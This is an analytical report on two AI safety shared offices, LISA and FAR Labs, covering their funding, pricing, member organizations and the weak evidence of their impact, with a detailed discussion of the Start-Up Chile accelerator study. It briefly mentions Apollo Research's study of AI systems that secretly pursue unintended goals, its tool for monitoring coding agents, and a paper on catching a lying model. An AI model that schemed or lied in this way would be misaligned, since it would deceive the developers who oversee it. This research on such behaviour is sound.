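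If Coefficient Giving lost interest in AI safety, LISA could lose its own grant just as ARENA and LASR Labs became less able to pay for desks. A commercial landlord with tenants in many industries faces less of this risk. LISA could rent to companies outside AI safety until it found another donor, but that would make the office less useful.

FAR.AI has more ways to raise money. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, it announced commitments from several funders and argued that a diverse funding base protects its independence. However, a donor who gives money for research might not let FAR.AI spend it on an office, and Coefficient Giving still provides much of the rest. A $12 million grant from Coefficient Giving pays for FAR.AI's research grants to academics and independent researchers.

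The three-year grant for FAR Labs should run out in 2027, as should FAR.AI's three-year general-support grant of $2.16 million from April 2024, recorded in Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)*. FAR.AI will therefore probably have to raise new money for itself and for the office, whose losses it would cover, at about the same time.

### Losing an anchor organization

Losing a large member organization would also hurt the operator, because an office's main costs don't fall much when people leave. The operator would save on meals but still owe the rent and the manager's salary.

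If LISA had 120 members, all paying for dedicated desks at the 2025 price, and an organization of 20 left, LISA would lose £10,800 a month before VAT. To replace that income, it would have to charge each of the other 100 members £108 more a month, a rise of 20 percent. Some of them might then leave too, which would push the price up again for the rest. The cash LISA held in June 2024 would have covered the initial loss for about ten weeks.

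FAR Labs had the same problem on a smaller scale in 2023, when four anchor organizations supplied most of its 30 or so members. If one of them had left with seven people, the office would have lost nearly a quarter of its membership. But FAR.AI uses the office itself and is unlikely to leave. It had more than 30 staff by 2025 and could give some of any empty desks to new employees. LISA had only five employees in 2024 and needs other people to fill nearly every desk.

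LISA's seasonal programmes make it less dependent on any one organization, though they leave gaps between cohorts. An operator could also ask its largest members for six months' notice before they leave, so that it has time to find a replacement. Many young organizations couldn't promise that, because they don't know whether they will have a grant in six months.

### Should members pay the full cost?

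If most members are spending grant money, charging them might seem pointless, because the donor could pay the operator directly and save everyone the invoices.

Sometimes a donor pays a member's fees. Open Philanthropy gave the Oxford AI Safety Initiative £23,575 to cover its access fees at a shared office in Oxford, according to Longterm Wiki's *Oxford AI Safety Initiative — Office Access*.

An advantage of charging members is that it tests whether they want the office. If a researcher costs her organization £70,000 a year in salary and taxes, a dedicated desk at LISA with meals adds about 17 percent. If the organization could spend that money on anything and still chose LISA, that would be good evidence that the office is worth the price. An organization that gets the desk free has much less reason to consider whether a cheaper office would do.

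Full prices also make it easier to see what a project costs. If an operator gets $14,000 in grants for each member and the members pay their dues from other grants, donors are covering those dues as well as the $14,000.

The best argument for a subsidy is that members help each other. A researcher who answers her neighbors' questions every week may be worth more to the office than she can afford to pay, and charging full price would keep her out. Subsidies also help people between grants, who have nobody else to pay for their desks. Many fellows who have just finished MATS are in that position.

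Tax is another reason for donors to fund LISA directly. LISA's £648 desk includes £108 of VAT, which a small research charity often can't reclaim. A donor who gives LISA £540 directly generally avoids the VAT. But LISA may then be unable to reclaim some of the VAT on its own rent and supplies, which would reduce the saving.

The right price also depends on how full the office is. When desks are empty, one more person costs the operator little beyond meals, so it makes sense to accept a researcher who can pay only £200 a month. Once the office is full, accepting her means turning away someone who would pay £648.

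A sensible compromise is to charge funded organizations the full cost and save the discounts for individuals and very new groups. LISA's core budget was close to this, since it reserved the subsidized space for individual researchers and new organizations. It is hard to decide when a group stops being new. An organization that has just raised £2 million can afford its own desks, but it is awkward to tell its founder that the rent is about to double. LISA could avoid some of that awkwardness by listing the full price, the discount, and the discount's review date on every invoice.

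## What became of the organizations housed there

Apollo Research and BlueDot Impact, two of LISA's early member organizations, have grown and opened offices in San Francisco. Leap Labs, the third early member, has stayed small and changed its main business. FAR.AI has published much less about the members of FAR Labs, but every early member it named was already operating before the office opened.

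| Organization | Started | Office | Latest known size | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | 2023, before LISA opened | LISA, from 2023 | About 35 in London and Europe | A company with investors and a second office in San Francisco |
| BlueDot Impact | 2022 | LISA, from 2023 | Eight in late 2025, with plans for 50 | Headquarters in San Francisco |
| Leap Labs | 2023, before LISA opened | LISA, from 2023 | One to ten | Unclear |
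| AI Impacts | 2014 | FAR Labs, by December 2023 | Unclear | Unclear |
| MATS | By October 2022 | FAR Labs and LISA, by 2023 | Unclear | Active |
| FAR.AI | July 2022 | FAR Labs, from March 2023 | More than 30 in 2025 | Active, and still runs the office |

### Apollo Research

Apollo Research announced its launch in May 2023, about four months before LISA opened. It studies scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. According to its *About Apollo*, Apollo tested OpenAI's o1 model before release in 2024 and ran tests for all the major AI companies in 2025.

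In January 2026, Apollo became a public benefit corporation, a company that can take investors' money but also has a stated public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) explained that demand for its work was growing quickly and a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. Apollo raised a first round of investment led by the fund 50Y and set up a team to build products, starting with a tool that monitors AI coding agents. To protect its mission, it reserved one of three board seats for a director independent of the company and its funders. The other two directors could still outvote this one, unless the seat carries a veto that Apollo didn't mention.

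Until then, Apollo had worked under a fiscal sponsor. The sponsor can't have been LISA, which doesn't appear to have launched its fiscal sponsorship service. For more than two years, then, Apollo used LISA's office while another organization sponsored it.

Apollo Research had opened its San Francisco office by May 2026. Its advertisement for a job starting in the third quarter of 2026 described a team of about 35 in London and Europe. It isn't clear whether the London staff still work from LISA. LASR Labs named Apollo as a user of LISA when recruiting for summer 2026, and Apollo doesn't seem to have announced a move.

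### BlueDot Impact

BlueDot Impact says it began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge, became an organization in 2022 and moved to London in 2023. It has since moved its headquarters to San Francisco. According to *BlueDot Leaving Party*, its invitation to a farewell at LISA, most of the staff were going to San Francisco to build the new office.

The invitation describes three years at LISA on three sites: Moorgate, Whitechapel and Shoreditch. LISA's first registered address was in Whitechapel, so Moorgate may have been a shared office that LISA's founders used before it formally opened.

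BlueDot trained 900 people in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, but its staff did not grow at the same rate. BlueDot said in *Head of Operations*, a job advertisement from about the end of 2025, that it had doubled from four people to eight in four months. So before the doubling, after roughly two years at LISA, it had about as many staff as the "handful" it says it started with.

BlueDot's hiring came with new funding. It raised $5 million in 2024 and $25 million in 2025, and now puts its total at $71 million. It plans to grow to 50 people over the next year. Funding seems to have affected the pace of hiring much more than the office did. But LISA may have been useful when BlueDot had less money, since four people running courses for thousands have little time to look after a building.

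### Leap Labs

Jessica Rumbelow started Leap Labs in 2023 after her research on "glitch tokens", fragments of text that make language models behave erratically, attracted wide interest. In its launch announcement, Leap Labs described itself as a US-incorporated, for-profit company building a general tool for interpreting AI models. It planned to grow quickly, partly because the field needed more jobs for safety researchers.

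That growth hasn't happened, as far as the public record shows. Speedinvest's *Leap Labs*, an undated entry on the investor's job board, lists one to ten employees and no current vacancies.

Leap Labs' customers and purpose have also changed. At its launch, it called using AI for scientific progress an "important side quest". In a later entry to a start-up contest, it presented automated scientific discovery as its product and named agricultural biology and materials science as its first markets. Its technique is much the same, as it uses interpretability to find patterns that a trained model has picked up in scientific data.

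Rumbelow wrote that Leap planned to stay at LISA for the foreseeable future, and LISA's strategy overview lists Leap as a member. LISA's February 2025 advertisement doesn't name Leap, but it listed only examples. If Leap left, its change of business could be one reason, because a company that analyzes crop data doesn't fit well in an office reserved for AI safety.

### The anchor organizations at FAR Labs

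FAR Labs drew most of its early members from four anchor organizations. *What's New at FAR.AI* named three organizations in the office, FAR.AI, AI Impacts and MATS, which are presumably three of the four. FAR.AI doesn't appear to have named the fourth.

Paul Christiano and Katja Grace founded AI Impacts in 2014, according to the EA Forum's *AI Impacts*, nine years before FAR Labs opened. The office may have helped AI Impacts with its work, but AI Impacts was hardly one of the "early-stage organizations" that FAR.AI wanted to incubate. MATS was already running in 2022, and FAR.AI itself was eight months old when it opened the office.

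One version of *Programs* also lists the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) as a member. QURI builds tools for forecasting and estimation, and it also predates FAR Labs. FAR.AI hasn't published its members' arrival dates, departure dates or staff numbers, so an outsider can't tell whether they grew faster or slower after moving in.

### Organizations that closed

No named member of either office is known to have closed, but this is weak evidence that members survive. Neither operator seems to publish a list of former members. An organization that ran out of money would disappear from the website, and its founders would have little reason to announce the closure. LISA and FAR.AI also tend to name their best-known members, which are the least likely to fail.

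The lack of reported failures matters because Fox and colleagues expected some of the ideas at LISA to fail. An operator could spend an afternoon listing every organization admitted since 2023, with its arrival date and what it is doing now, and the list would show whether any did.

### Housing and incubating

An office incubates an organization if it helps the organization form or survive a period in which it would otherwise have failed. If the organization arrives with founders, a plan and some money, and would probably have existed anyway, the office only houses it.

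LISA and FAR Labs can't have helped to found any of the six organizations in the table, one of which, FAR.AI, founded FAR Labs. They could still have helped the others survive. Whether they did depends partly on where each organization got what it needed.

Apollo got its legal home from a sponsor and its money from foundations and, later, investors. BlueDot grew as it received large donations. Rumbelow had raised the money to start Leap before LISA opened. LISA gave all three a place to work, staff to run it and some useful introductions, possibly including one to Leap's first research hire. These are real contributions to a young organization, but a founder can replace a lost office within weeks, while losing her only grant may force the organization to close.

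The best candidates for organizations incubated at LISA are those from Catalyze Impact's pilot, though Catalyze did most of the incubation. FAR.AI's closest case is the Safe AI Forum, which later became independent, but FAR.AI sponsored it outside FAR Labs.

### The papers LISA listed

In its appeal to donors, LISA wrote that it had been open since September 2023. Its list of what had happened since then included five recent papers with authors who mainly worked from its office.

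*The Reversal Curse* showed that a language model trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A. *How to Catch an AI Liar* detected lies by asking a model unrelated follow-up questions. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* helped popularize sparse autoencoders in interpretability research. *Taken out of context* studied situational awareness, and *Copy Suppression* explained what a single component of a language model does.

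Four of the five papers first appeared in September 2023, the month LISA opened, and *Copy Suppression* appeared in early October. A machine-learning paper usually takes months of experiments and writing, so the authors must have done nearly all the work before LISA existed. Some authors may have shared an earlier office in London with MATS fellows and other safety researchers. In that case the papers could be evidence for shared offices in general, but they aren't evidence of what LISA did after it opened.

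LISA claimed only that the authors worked there, which was accurate. A donor reading quickly could easily have thought the office had produced five papers in its first few months.

A better test would compare the papers researchers published at least a year after they arrived with those they had published before arriving. Even this would be imperfect, because early-career researchers usually publish more each year wherever they work.

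### Residents who were hired elsewhere

In the same appeal, LISA reported that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the British government's institute and several universities had hired residents to do AI safety research. It gave no names, dates or totals.

Timing is a problem here too, because LISA made the claim within its first months and hiring at a large AI company often takes several months. Some of these residents had probably applied, or at least done the work that got them hired, before they had a desk at LISA.

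LISA also has to decide whether such a hire is good news, and Fox and colleagues thought it was. They argued that the strongest people also have well-paid offers outside AI safety, so an attractive office could keep them in the field until a suitable job came up. They added that LISA would still have a purpose for those who stayed, because companies ignore many research agendas.

There are serious reasons not to count these moves as successes. An AI company can use safety research to make its products more reliable and easier to sell, which helps it build more powerful systems sooner. People who think the leading companies are already moving too fast may see a new safety hire at one of them as a loss. An employee may also be less free to publish an unwelcome result or publicly criticize the company. If she was working on a research agenda that industry neglects, she will probably have to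 drop it, which undoes part of what LISA set out to do.

How much the field gains when a researcher takes a safety job depends mainly on what she would have done otherwise. One of LISA's stated aims was to move people into AI safety who would have had other careers. The field gains a researcher when a physicist who was about to take a job in finance joins Google DeepMind's safety team instead. It may gain very little if an independent researcher leaves a promising neglected project for a post that another strong candidate would have filled.

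One large advantage of working inside a company is access. In September 2026, Apollo Research argued that outside testers need to be embedded in AI companies with the same access as employees, because testing a finished model could not have caught recent incidents that arose much earlier in development. If the companies agree, a researcher could see how a model is trained without becoming an employee, and the choice between access and independence would be less stark.

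LISA counts almost any outcome for a resident as a success. It counts residents who stay as doing supported research, and those who leave for industry, academia or government as having advanced their careers. LISA could set a stricter standard by recording what former residents work on a year after leaving and whether their old projects continued.

### Why strong members prove little

Suppose 100 researchers apply for 20 desks, and the operator is good at picking the strongest. Without a desk, 60 percent of the 20 researchers chosen as members would find a safety job within a year, compared with 20 percent of the other 80. Suppose also that a desk raises the members' chances from 60 to 65 percent.

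An outsider who compares members with rejected applicants will see 65 percent against 20 and may conclude that the office adds 45 points. It adds five. The other 40 were there before anyone moved in:

observed difference (45) = effect of the office (5) + difference in the people admitted (40)

These figures are invented, but LISA has the same problem because its founders wanted residents with a record of good research or a convincing reference. The better an operator is at choosing members, the less we can learn about the office from those members' success.

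Comparing an organization before and after it moved in doesn't isolate the effect of the office. Apollo grew while demand for its work was, by its own account, rising fast. An organization with its own lease would also have benefited from that demand.

Different kinds of evidence deal with the problem to different degrees.

| Evidence | Example | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
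| Testimonial | A Leap Labs hire who met the founder in the office | That something happened | How often it happens, and whether it would have happened elsewhere |
| Survey of a whole group | ARENA's end-of-course ratings | How many people felt helped | Whether they are right about the cause |
| Comparison of people who chose differently | MATS extension fellows at LISA and those working remotely | Whether the two groups' results differ | Whether the office or the choice explains it |
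| Comparison of applicants just above and below a cutoff | Start-Up Chile | The effect on applicants near the cutoff | The effect on obvious admissions |

In his testimonial for LISA, Henry Sleight of MATS called the office "highly counterfactual", meaning that MATS's fellows would otherwise have gone without this help. He was in a good position to know that MATS had no other office ready, but he couldn't know what MATS would have arranged if LISA had never opened. A commercial coworking company could have supplied at least the desks. He also said that fellows had commented on being more productive there, which is a second-hand report of their impressions of their own output.

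### The Start-Up Chile study

The best evidence on how workspace affects new organizations comes from a government programme in Santiago. *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2017) examines Start-Up Chile, which brings founders from around the world to Chile for six months. Each start-up gets about $40,000 in cash, without giving up any ownership, and a place in a shared office. About a fifth also get training in an "entrepreneurship school", so the researchers could study the combination of cash and workspace with and without training.

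Outside judges scored each application, and Start-Up Chile usually took the top 100 in each round. A start-up ranked 98th is probably about as good as one ranked 103rd, so later differences in their performance are more likely to come from the programme than from talent. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. The sample contained 3,258 applicants, 616 of which took part.

The cutoff wasn't strict. Some winners turned down their places, and the government sometimes preferred younger companies to higher-ranked ones. Ranking above the line raised the chance of taking part by only about 16.6 percentage points. The researchers corrected for this in a way that amounts to a division:

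effect of taking part = jump in results at the cutoff ÷ jump in participation at the cutoff

For example, if start-ups just above the line were one percentage point more likely to raise money, the estimated effect of taking part would be 1 ÷ 0.166, or about six percentage points.

Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee compared applicants near the cutoff and found that the basic programme of cash and workspace had no significant effect on fundraising, staff numbers, sales or survival. Their estimates switched between positive and negative depending on the method. Among all applicants, participants were 5.6 percentage points more likely than the others to raise money afterward, even after allowing for differences such as founders' age and earlier fundraising. One explanation for this gap is that the judges had picked better companies.

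### What the training added

Two months into the programme, start-ups could compete for a place in the school by giving a five-minute pitch. The staff generally rejected those that scored below 3.6, so the researchers could use that score as a second cutoff. Scoring above it raised the chance of admission by about 52 percentage points. This part of the study covered the 276 start-ups that competed, 59 of which got in.

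The school was modest. Founders met for half an hour every month with staff, other founders and an industry expert, where they set goals and had to account for their progress. They also represented the programme at public events and met its prominent guests.

The estimated effects of the school combined with cash and workspace were large.

| Result | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Chance of raising further money | Up 21 percentage points |
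| Average amount raised | From about $37,000 to $112,000 |
| Average number of employees | From 0.9 to 1.8 |
| Survival | No clear effect |

The researchers measured these results up to 4.75 years after a start-up could have entered the programme. They suggest that stubborn founders can keep a company alive without help, but need skills and contacts to make it grow.

These estimates are large but not very secure. Leaving out a single influential start-up makes two of the six main results statistically insignificant, even by a lenient standard. The school also gave its members publicity and a mark of approval, so investors may have responded to the selection rather than to anything the founders learned. Leatherbee sat on Start-Up Chile's advisory board during the research, though the finding about the basic programme was not favourable.

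The lack of an effect from cash and workspace is also uncertain, because dividing by 0.166 multiplies random noise about sixfold along with any real effect. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee calculated that most versions of their analysis had enough data to detect an effect, but they could still have missed a small benefit. They also suggest that the programme may have helped good companies succeed sooner and bad ones fail sooner, which would be useful but would leave the average effect near zero.

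### How far this carries over to nonprofits

Like the organizations that LISA and FAR Labs hope to attract, the start-ups were young and small, with two or three employees on average. But several differences limit the comparison.

The first is that the researchers measured success by money raised, staff, sales and survival. These are reasonable measures for companies, but a safety nonprofit can do excellent work with four people, as BlueDot did, or raise a lot of money for a research agenda that turns out to be useless. Start-Up Chile also offered its office for six months, while a LISA member may stay for three years and get to know the neighbors much better.

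Its participants also worked in many industries. A safety researcher may benefit more from a neighbor who knows interpretability than one start-up does from another chosen at random. But the study of start-ups in a coworking hub suggests the opposite for choices of software, where companies learned more from those in different markets than from those in their own. So it isn't obvious whether working in the same field makes neighbors more or less useful to each other.

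An office's approval may matter more to nonprofits than to companies. A company can approach hundreds of investors and, eventually, customers, while AI safety nonprofits depend on a few funders who know the people running the offices. A place at LISA might reassure those funders even if working there did not improve the organization's work. That would help the member but not necessarily the field, since the grant could otherwise have gone to an equally good group that LISA had no room for.

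The study's most useful lesson for operators is that regular guidance took little time. Half-hour monthly meetings with ten member organizations would take five hours a month, plus preparation. LISA's planned fellowships and FAR.AI's planned management training would have offered some kind of guidance, but neither seems to have gone ahead. The two offices therefore provide workspace without the $40,000 that Start-Up Chile added to it, a combination for which the study found no benefit, and mostly leave out the guidance that seemed to work.

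An operator could test whether a desk in its office helps people find safety work. When LISA has more equally good applicants than free desks, for example, it could choose among them by lottery and follow both groups for a year. If half of those without a desk found safety work and 70 percent of those with one did, LISA would need about 93 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. An office planned for 120 people would rarely have more than a few desks free at once, so the test would take several years or need the cooperation of both offices. Detecting a smaller effect, such as five percentage points, would require well over 1,000 people in each group.

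Until then, LISA and FAR.AI could record which applicants they nearly accepted and ask them a year later where they work and what they have finished. This would be less reliable than a lottery, but it would show what became of similar people who didn't get a desk.
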